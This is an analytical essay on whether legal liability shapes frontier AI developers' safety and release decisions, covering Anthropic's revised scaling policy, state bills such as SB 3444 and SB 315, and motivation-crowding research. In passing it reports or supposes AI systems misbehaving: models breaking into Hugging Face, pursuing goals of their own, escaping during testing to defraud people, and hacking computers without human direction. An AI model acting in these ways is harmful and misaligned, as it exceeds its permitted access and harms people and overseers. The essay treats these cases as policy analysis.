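Outside reviewers have less power. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish criticism that could embarrass it. But they receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, have 30 days to comment, and can't veto a launch the way an aircraft lessor could ground an airline.

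The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition isn't met if AI merely keeps progress from slowing down. What happens next depends on competitors:

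| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival with weak safety measures is close | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

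Anthropic's policy doesn't mention liability or assign the company's lawyers a role in approving models. Legal considerations arise mainly over disclosure. Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a risk report to comply with the law or protect confidential information, and from the reviewers' version to preserve its legal rights.

The omission of liability is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic aims to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their costs for the world at large, and compensating victims moves money from Anthropic to them without adding to the world's costs. A developer that sincerely followed this rule would count all of the victims' losses, including those no court could compensate, so it would be more cautious than one that counted only the damages it expected to pay. A lawyer would also advise the company against writing that it might delay a model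 to avoid being sued.

Still, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait when a careless rival is close, even if more testing would cut the risk from its own model by one percentage point. Liability could give it a financial reason to do so. In the earlier worked example, waiting would cost $850 million but avoid $2.5 billion in expected liability. With a $20 billion cap, waiting would avoid only $100 million, which is less than it would cost. A cap therefore matters most when a careless rival is close, because that is where Anthropic's policy commits it to the least.

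### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the first version, published in September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If its safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop, whatever its rivals did and even if it fell behind them.

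On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a conditional policy. It said that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

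Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, gives RAND Security Level 4 as an example. This standard, meant to protect models from most attacks by leading state hackers, became a recommendation for the industry. GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", though it stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

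The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others didn't. A critic in the LessWrong comments replied that Anthropic could have written that it would follow its rules only if others did the same, but the old policy clearly read as unconditional, so the change was "massive".

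The critic has the better argument about what readers could reasonably have expected. A condition in a promise is different from a right to amend the promise, because anyone relying on the promise can check whether the condition has been met. But, as the defense shows, Anthropic could always rewrite the old policy if it became too burdensome, so the main thing holding the company to it was the embarrassment of changing it.

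The policy was also becoming harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later. The person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the promise because keeping it was about to become burdensome.

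Since then Anthropic has asked for ways to pause all developers at once. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In June its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

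Liability could in principle solve part of the problem that Anthropic described, because careless rivals would have to pay damages too, at least if US courts can reach them. But Anthropic's policy doesn't propose it. The company thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety case is good enough, probably under national regulations that countries coordinate. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect the threat of liability to restrain its competitors.

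Liability may even encourage developers to promise less. A jury would more readily see carelessness in a broken promise to stop than in a missed goal that the company had labeled ambitious and nonbinding. Lawyers who worry about catastrophic damages might therefore prefer Anthropic's new policy, even though it gives the company more freedom to take risks. There is no sign that this motivated Anthropic, whose stated concern about rivals is enough to explain the change.

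### Rivals' rules and a disputed legal opinion

Other developers have made similar allowances for competition. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required the company to have safeguards before it released a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and while it was developing one with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. An internal group advised OpenAI's leaders, who made the decision.

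Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework was stricter as written. Meta would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk, and would not release one that posed a "high" risk, until it had reduced the risk.

Lawyers can still affect a release by deciding whether a safety rule applies. In 2023, OpenAI had a joint safety board with Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the board's review. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied having said that.

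This account emerged from the conflict that led to Altman's brief removal in November 2023, and the people involved had reasons to present events in their own way. Altman may have misunderstood something he was told. But if the report is accurate, a supposed legal opinion served as a reason to skip a safety check. The disagreement was about the company's internal procedures, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone discussed what OpenAI might owe if the model caused harm.

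Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, and called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The break-in could have led to a lawsuit because it affected other companies' systems. But Altman explained the pause in terms of security, and his reaction resembles that of the executives who told Kunreuther and Useem that they took disasters seriously only after one had happened.

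### A trillion dollars of computing

Anthropic's scaling decisions are easier to see than its reasons for delaying a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing, on top of the $895.4 billion in commitments mentioned earlier. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion alone.

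The risks that Mills reports from this part of the prospectus are commercial, and concern weak demand for the models rather than harm the models might cause. Customers can cut their usage quickly, but some contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its computing needs before, and warns that overestimating them would leave it paying for idle machines.

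Anthropic's safety policy doesn't tie the size of a training run to liability either. The 2024 version required a full assessment whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Under the current version, Anthropic reports on risk every three to six months and when a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. A larger model may need more testing under both versions, but neither requires Anthropic to estimate what the model could cost in damages before ordering the computers.

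Such an estimate might not change the order anyway. Suppose that Anthropic expects a profit of 10%, or about $90 billion, on its $895.4 billion, and that a disaster would cost it $250 billion on average, as in the worked example without a cap. The chance of a disaster would have to reach about 36% before expected liability equaled the profit. At 1%, expected liability would be $2.5 billion, less than 3% of the profit. With a $20 billion cap, even a certain disaster would cost only $10 billion on average. This calculation exaggerates the effect of liability because it ignores delays in payment and assumes that Anthropic could pay in full.

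However, the commitments make a large judgment more dangerous. Anthropic warns that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, force it to repay debt early and threaten its access to computing. Before its share sale, it had about $77 billion in liquid funds beyond the payments due within a year. A judgment larger than that could have left it unable to make those payments without raising new money, even though its business was worth far more. A $20 billion cap would remove most of that danger. But the commitments also make delay more expensive, because Anthropic must keep paying while a finished model sits unused.

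## Does the industry's lobbying show that it fears liability?

Lobbying takes money, staff time and goodwill, whereas a company can add a warning to its prospectus for almost nothing. Economists often infer what people value from what they spend money on, a method called revealed preference. By that reasoning, developers who lobby for laws that limit their liability presumably expect liability to cost them something. It is harder to tell whether they expect it to cost enough to change when they release a model.

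### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislators debated SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. An early version would have let the state penalize a company for breaking the bill's rules even if no harm had yet occurred.

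In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators moved from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model". Under that model, the state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of telling them which precautions to take. Legislators made many of the changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that considering a company's safety protocol when assessing its liability "creates real incentives" to think about and plan for foreseeable risks. It still objected to parts of the bill that let the state act before any harm.

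Here Anthropic, a frontier developer, stated plainly that liability can influence companies, although it described an effect on planning, not on launch dates. A company that believed in deterrence would ask for liability, but a company that ignored remote damages would make the same request, since it would trade rules it had to obey every year for compensation it never expected to pay. Victims could already sue for negligence, so the request would have added little to Anthropic's legal exposure.

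OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, favored a veto to protect open innovation. Elon Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The opposition doesn't show that developers feared damages in particular, because the bill also provided for audits and fines and required developers to be able to shut their models down.

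### Europe and Congress

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. Both changes would have made developers more likely to pay damages. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

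Technology trade groups had called the directive unnecessary because the European Union had just extended its product liability rules to software. Those rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and no longer let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products. But a company could dislike either law because it might face thousands of modest claims, even if it never considered a catastrophe.

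The same is true of the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. US courts have disagreed on whether AI systems are products, and the bill would settle that question. It would help the families now suing OpenAI as much as the victims of a blackout. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* would make similar changes in that state. Under that bill, a business that substantially changed an AI system it uses would also count as the system's developer.

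Much of the industry's lobbying has concerned who makes the rules. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to exempt developers from California's safety rules if they complied with federal or international ones, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay. Anthropic also prefers federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but it endorsed California's SB 53 because it didn't want to wait for Congress. It liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

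*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but that six months later Illinois and other states were increasingly doing so. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte has offered mandatory transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Such a moratorium would not necessarily affect damages, because negligence claims rest on general tort law. Companies that support one may simply want to avoid 50 different sets of rules.

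### What SB 3444 would have covered

Illinois bill SB 3444 is better evidence because it dealt directly with catastrophic liability. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

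The harm also had to come about in one of two ways. Either someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from the swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears would probably qualify, but the blackout in the first section would not, because criminals directed the attack.

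To get this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results at release. The bill had no explicit provision removing the protection if the developer later ignored its protocol. It also waived both requirements for a model the developer did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Alternatively, a developer with a similar protocol could qualify by accepting the EU's safety terms. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, so it might have qualified with little extra effort.

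The bill would have shielded developers from liability even for ordinary carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores a company's state of mind. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly complete protection in return for very little.

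The size threshold would have given developers more financial reason to prevent a disaster just below it than one just above it. At $10 million per death, a careless developer would owe $990 million if its model caused 99 deaths in a single incident and nothing if it caused 100.

### How the two Illinois bills ended

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for SB 3444, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would create friction without improving safety much. PPC Land (2026) also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations told Munis that transparency laws should not give companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

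Anthropic instead backed the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have required developers to publish and follow safety plans and undergo outside audits, protected whistleblowers, and set civil penalties. Munis reports that it would also have made developers liable for death, injury or severe emotional distress that their models caused to children. It would not have made developers liable to the victims of catastrophes.

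By mid-April Cunningham was saying that the final version of SB 3444 was "highly unlikely" to contain sweeping liability relief. OpenAI changed its position on May 12, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it brought state rules closer to emerging national standards, and that people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for support.

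Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to accept. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that the bill's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill's text is even harder to reconcile with it, because the safety protocol and the test summary were only conditions for getting the shield, and without the shield the bill would have required almost nothing of anyone.

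The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Unless legislators revive it, it will expire when their current term ends in January 2027. SB 3261 didn't pass either. It was still in committee on May 15, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026), but its main ideas went into SB 315, which the Illinois House passed unanimously later that month.

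OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Transformer infers that neither company expected the bill to burden it much. A group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. The new law rules out private suits, so legislators rejected the liability shield without adding any liability for catastrophes.

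### What lobbying can reveal

A company should lobby for a liability shield if it expects the shield to save it more than the lobbying costs. Lobbying costs far less than delaying a model, and a law can cover every future model, while a delay makes only one model safer. A company can therefore have good reason to lobby even when its expected liability is far too small to justify delaying a release.

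Suppose a developer expects to release 20 models over the next ten years, each with the same expected liability for catastrophes. Spending $10 million on lobbying would raise the chance of a complete national liability shield by ten percentage points. Delaying one model would cost $850 million, as in the earlier example, and would halve that model's risk.

| Expected liability for all 20 models | Value of lobbying | Value of delaying one model | What the developer does |
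|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $1.25 million | Neither |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $25 million | Lobbies but doesn't delay |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $250 million | Lobbies but doesn't delay |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | Lobbies and delays |

Lobbying is worthwhile for this developer once the total exceeds $100 million, but delaying a launch is worthwhile only once it exceeds $34 billion. Its lobbying would therefore suggest that the total is probably above $100 million, but not whether it is above $34 billion, which we would need to know to predict how a liability shield would affect launch dates.

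A shield in one state is worth much less. If a developer faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster, and a 50% chance of having to pay for it, its expected liability is $250 million a year. About 4% of Americans live in Illinois. If victims were spread evenly across the country and each state's law governed its own residents' claims, an Illinois shield would save the developer about $10 million a year. That could justify sending someone to testify in the state capital, but it is just over 1% of the cost of the delay. OpenAI may have hoped for more, since it told Munis that it wanted state laws to inform a national framework.

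The size of the industry's lobbying budgets doesn't show whether it fears liability. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), but that money also covered unrelated subjects, such as antitrust and taxes. Companies that feared losing tens of billions of dollars to catastrophic liability might still spend this little. In most industries, companies spend far less on lobbying than favorable laws are worth to them, partly because extra money soon stops winning votes.

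A credible threat to stop work, like the one General Electric wrote into its reactor contracts in the 1950s, would be stronger evidence of fear than lobbying is. Nothing in OpenAI's reported testimony suggests that the company would have held back a model if Illinois had refused the liability shield.

### Other reasons to lobby

AI developers probably resist laws like the AI LEAD Act partly because they fear small, frequent claims. That fear can't explain support for SB 3444, which did not limit claims by individual users. The Raines, for example, could still have sued OpenAI. The bill's shield covered only damages for very large disasters, so OpenAI's support is some evidence that it counted such damages as a possible cost.

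OpenAI may also have wanted to limit compliance costs by using a weak bill to head off a stricter one, such as SB 3261, and have cared little about the liability shield itself. A shield would also have given investors one less risk to consider before a share sale, and might have made insurance easier to find. If investors then charged OpenAI less for capital, the shield could have sped up its scaling even if its executives had never considered catastrophic damages.

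OpenAI's reversal probably had more to do with reputation. A poll cited by Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigned for SB 315, found that 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. OpenAI disowned the shield about five weeks after Wired reported its support for the bill, and its legal exposure can hardly have changed in that time. OpenAI also gave up little, since by then the bill's sponsor expected to remove the shield. The reversal therefore doesn't show that OpenAI stopped caring about catastrophic damages.

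OpenAI moved further in the same direction over the summer. In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it took a new approach to negotiating a California chatbot law named after Adam Raine (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). The break-in gave OpenAI more reason to fear lawsuits, yet it responded by asking for tougher rules, so its public positions are evidently a poor guide to how much liability it expects.

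Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is equally ambiguous. The company may believe that developers should answer for the harm they cause. But if a liability shield in Illinois was worth only about $10 million a year to Anthropic, the company could give that up to protect its reputation as the safer developer. If Anthropic really is safer than its rivals, liability would also cost them more than it would cost Anthropic.

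### Ball's case against tort law

Some people support a liability shield on principle. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that tort law is a poor way to govern frontier model development. The paper dates from the year before OpenAI hired Dean Ball as head of strategic futures, which happened in June 2026 according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

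Ball accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes during testing and defrauds people, but he objects to making developers pay when customers misuse a model to hurt someone else. A phone company owes nothing to the victims of a swindler who uses its lines, and nobody would sue a power company because a customer misused electricity. Such technologies have so many uses that legislators address their misuse through statutes and regulation, and Ball expects AI to become just as basic. Foreseeability would not limit negligence claims much, because people use intelligence for everything they do, so a company that sells it could arguably foresee almost any harm.

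Ball also has practical objections. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. Developers that publish their models' weights would face something close to strict liability, because a plaintiff could always argue that a closed model would have had stronger safeguards. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries, and victims receive only about half of the money awarded.

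Judges and juries with no particular expertise would also write the first safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set the US industry back by much more than a month while it competes with China. He therefore believes tort law can slow developers down. But in his account the delay comes after a court has ruled, so it doesn't depend on whether executives pay attention to remote losses beforehand.

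The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a power company can't see what its customers do with the current, whereas a developer can watch for dangerous requests and refuse them. Ball lists this among the tasks that only a developer can take on. Negligence law also wouldn't make a developer liable for everything people do with AI, only for foreseeable harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Ball's point about uncertainty is stronger, because nobody yet knows what juries will consider reasonable.

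Ball's proposal would let developers choose between ordinary tort law and oversight by government-licensed private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit each developer once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could lose its certificate for breaking the standards, and a negligent private body could lose its license. SB 3444 had no such outside check on whether a developer's safety protocol was any good.

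The two shields would also cover different disasters:

| Disaster | SB 3444 | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals direct a model to shut down a power grid | No shield | Shield |
| Terrorists use a model to make a biological weapon that kills 1,000 people | Shield | Shield |
| A released model, acting alone, hacks computers and causes $300 billion in damage | Shield | Probably no shield |

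*Assumes that the developer meets each scheme's conditions and is at most ordinarily negligent.*

Ball's scheme could reveal how much developers value protection from liability, because they would have to give something up for it. If a private body demanded six more weeks of testing and a developer agreed in order to keep its immunity, that immunity would probably be worth at least six weeks' delay to the developer. The developer might also agree because customers liked the certificate, but its choice would still be better evidence than a letter to a legislator.

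### Share prices and launch dates

Investors' reactions to a bill can show how much liability they expect a company to face, as they did for California's utilities. This test could not have worked well for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when SB 3444 stalled. Alphabet and Meta did, but a $1 billion change in expected liability is 0.03% of the value of a $3 trillion company, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements.

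Launch dates aren't much evidence either. Transformer reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 the week SB 315 passed the Illinois House, six weeks after Opus 4.7. The failure of the liability shield, SB 3444, clearly didn't stop Anthropic from launching models quickly. But experts had told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass, so its failure can't have changed what developers expected to owe.

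Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, the reaction of share prices to an unexpected law would be a better test. If Congress capped developers' liability without warning, and the shares of a developer worth $2 trillion rose 2% more than the market, investors would be valuing the cap at about $40 billion, though the developer's managers might value it differently.

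## Could financial liability weaken safety commitments made for moral reasons?

The calculations so far have counted only money, but many people at frontier developers say they want to prevent a disaster because causing one would be wrong. Adding or removing a financial incentive can change people's moral or civic motives, an effect known as motivation crowding, though economists long assumed that financial incentives simply add to moral ones. If this happens at AI companies, liability could make them more or less careful than its expected cost alone would. No experiment has tested motivation crowding in AI companies, so the evidence comes from studies of parents, villagers and students, and a few studies of other organizations.

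### Late parents and nuclear waste

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began fining parents 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for being at least ten minutes late. Late pickups at those six rose from an average of 8 a week per center to about 16, while the other four stayed at 9 or 10. After 12 weeks of fines, the six centers dropped the penalty, but late pickups there stayed high, at about 19 a week per center.

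The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a center would eventually expel their child. The fine gave them reason to think nothing worse would happen, and they tested this by coming late more often.

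A liability cap could have a similar effect. Without one, an executive might vaguely fear that a disaster would ruin the company. With a $20 billion cap, the executive would know the most the company could owe victims and could compare that sum with the profit from an early launch.

Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect with payments instead of fines. They asked 305 Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that 50.8% said yes when the question didn't mention money, but only 24.6% did when it included a payment. In a second survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The payments offered were several thousand dollars a year, and almost nobody who refused changed their mind when offered more. The residents seem to have seen accepting the site as a civic duty until they were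 offered money. But they were only answering a survey, and some may have taken the money as a sign of danger or as a bribe.

An American survey found a weaker effect. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) asked 1,001 Nevada residents about a planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. Annual payments didn't significantly reduce opposition. Residents' willingness to accept the site depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was.

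### When a fine works

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their experiment in ten centers and again found that a fine increased lateness. This time they followed individual families, and lateness increased most among those who had often been late before the fine. If AI companies behaved the same way, liability for catastrophes would reduce care most at the developers that were already the least careful.

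Other researchers have found the opposite. In an online survey about the day-care problem, respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late, and they returned to their original answers once the fine was gone. People may not behave as they say they would, but a French town got a similar result with real parents. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examines Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centers in January 2013. Late pickups fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

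The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not by what it cost the town. The fine also rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases, so parents had no reason to think a small payment was the worst that could happen. But Deschamps and Pénin can't tell which of these features mattered, because the town introduced them all together.

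Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives sometimes strengthened people's social motives but more often weakened them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think the outcome depends on what people take the incentive to mean. Ireland put a small tax on plastic bags in 2002 after a large publicity campaign about the harm they did, and bag use fell 94% within two weeks. The researchers in Haifa, by contrast, gave parents no reason for the fine.

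People also care about why someone is threatening them. In one experiment, an investor sent money to a trustee, who decided how much to send back. When investors demanded most of the joint gain and threatened to fine trustees who refused, trustees returned much less than when investors had chosen not to use the threat. When investors asked for no more than half the gain, the threat made no significant difference. Incentives also tend to work better when the people subject to them helped choose them.

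Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that where incentives crowd out moral motives, governments may sometimes need stronger incentives rather than weaker ones. They compare this to a doctor who may need to prescribe a larger dose of a treatment that works less well than expected. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise suggest that no parent would have been late if the fine had been very large. A $500 billion judgment is extremely large, but an executive who expects never to pay it may respond as if it were small.

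### Do organizations behave like parents?

*Crowding in or crowding out?* notes that few studies have examined how financial incentives affect businesses' own motives for protecting the environment. One study of organizations, however, resembles the day-care experiment. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues, 2008) examined patients in Norway who stayed in hospital longer than necessary while waiting for a long-term care provider to take them. One large hospital fined the providers' owners for these delays, and another didn't. Delays became shorter or less common when providers moved from the area of the hospital that imposed fines to the area of the one that didn't, and longer or more common when providers moved the other way.

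In *Government regulation, business leaders' motivations and environmental performance of SMEs*, Graafland and Bovenberg (2019) surveyed 2,373 small and medium-sized firms in 12 European countries. Regulation improved the firms' environmental performance directly but also weakened their leaders' own motives for protecting the environment. Overall, it helped only in firms whose leaders had little motivation to begin with. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only 3.7% of the companies contacted responded and the firms may have described themselves too favorably.

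By the same pattern, liability would do the most good where a developer's leaders cared least about safety and might do harm where they cared a lot. Graafland and Bovenberg expect crowding to be weaker in large companies, where the owner's values matter less. But Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, and Anthropic's founders have kept much of their control, so these companies may resemble owner-managed firms more than their size suggests.

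Moral commitments seem to need some outside pressure. Short and Toffel (2010) conclude in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* that self-regulation can make use of companies' sense of what is right but can't replace enforcement. Companies with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. According to Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, the findings show that regulators' scrutiny does more than their threats to make companies keep such promises. If AI companies are similar, giving outside evaluators access to models may protect a moral commitment better than the prospect of a lawsuit.

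### Price or duty?

Strict liability is the rule most likely to make developers treat a moral duty as a price, because they pay for a disaster whether or not they did anything wrong. An insurance premium looks even more like a price because it is a regular yearly bill. The Haifa day-care centers likewise added their fines to parents' monthly fees. If executives thought they had already paid for a disaster, they would release models sooner whenever the premium was less than the cost of waiting.

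Unlike strict liability, negligence requires a finding that the company failed in its duty to other people. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes quote the 18th-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought a punishment could be "a moral lesson" because it attached shame to the offense. A negligence verdict could confirm what a developer's safety staff already believe and lead the company to release models later. If motivation crowding matters, the strict liability that Weil prefers has the disadvantage of lacking this moral judgment.

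Liability could also strengthen the position of safety staff who can't win an argument on moral grounds alone. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. A manager who can tell the finance department that three more weeks of testing would avoid $1 billion in expected damages may be more persuasive than one who can only say that testing is right. But if the estimate is only $20 million, it becomes an argument for launching, and the manager may find it hard to return to the moral argument.

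### What a cap would do to a moral motive

Executives might take a cap on liability as a sign that society has accepted the possibility of a disaster and decided how much developers should pay for one. If so, even leaders who had never worried about damages might release models sooner. But a cap could also leave executives' sense of duty to their company's mission intact. That duty would then be the main restraint, and release dates would change only where duty alone wasn't enough to delay a launch.

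Take the usual $850 million cost of delay and a 50% chance of having to pay for a $500 billion disaster. Suppose that waiting would remove a 0.2% chance of that disaster. Expected liability falls by $500 million without a cap and by $20 million with a $20 billion cap, so money alone never justifies waiting. Suppose also that the developer's leaders would give up $900 million out of duty if money didn't affect their motives. This sum is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The table adds the value of duty to the liability avoided, in millions of dollars:

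| Effect on the leaders' sense of duty | No cap | $20 billion cap | Full shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400: waits | 920: waits | 900: waits |
| Liability halves it, but it recovers under a shield | 950: waits | 470: launches | 900: waits |
| Liability halves it for good | 950: waits | 470: launches | 450: launches |
| Liability raises it by a quarter | 1,625: waits | 1,145: waits | 900: waits |
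| A cap or shield halves it | 1,400: waits | 470: launches | 450: launches |

In the second row, the cap does more harm than a complete liability shield because the developer still thinks about disaster in financial terms, but the sum is too small to matter. The Haifa results make the third row more plausible than the second, since the parents' behavior didn't recover after the fine ended. Developers have been subject to negligence law since their founding, so liability may already have changed their motives as much as it ever will. If so, a new cap or shield would weaken or remove the financial incentive without necessarily restoring the sense of moral duty.

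Examples like the late pickup are probably too pessimistic a guide to how people would treat a disaster. Most people can imagine paying to be 20 minutes late, but few would think compensation made it acceptable to cause a hundred deaths. The risk that liability crowds out moral motives seems greater for smaller decisions, such as whether to skip one more week of tests that nobody expects to reveal a problem.

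### How firmly do the mission structures bind?

If a cap left the mission as the main restraint, its strength would depend on whether the company's structure protected it. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, but the victims of a blackout couldn't sue the companies' directors for neglecting the public's interests. Only stockholders can, and in a listed company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Judges also defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision. Public benefit status therefore lets a board delay a launch for moral reasons but will rarely force it to. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

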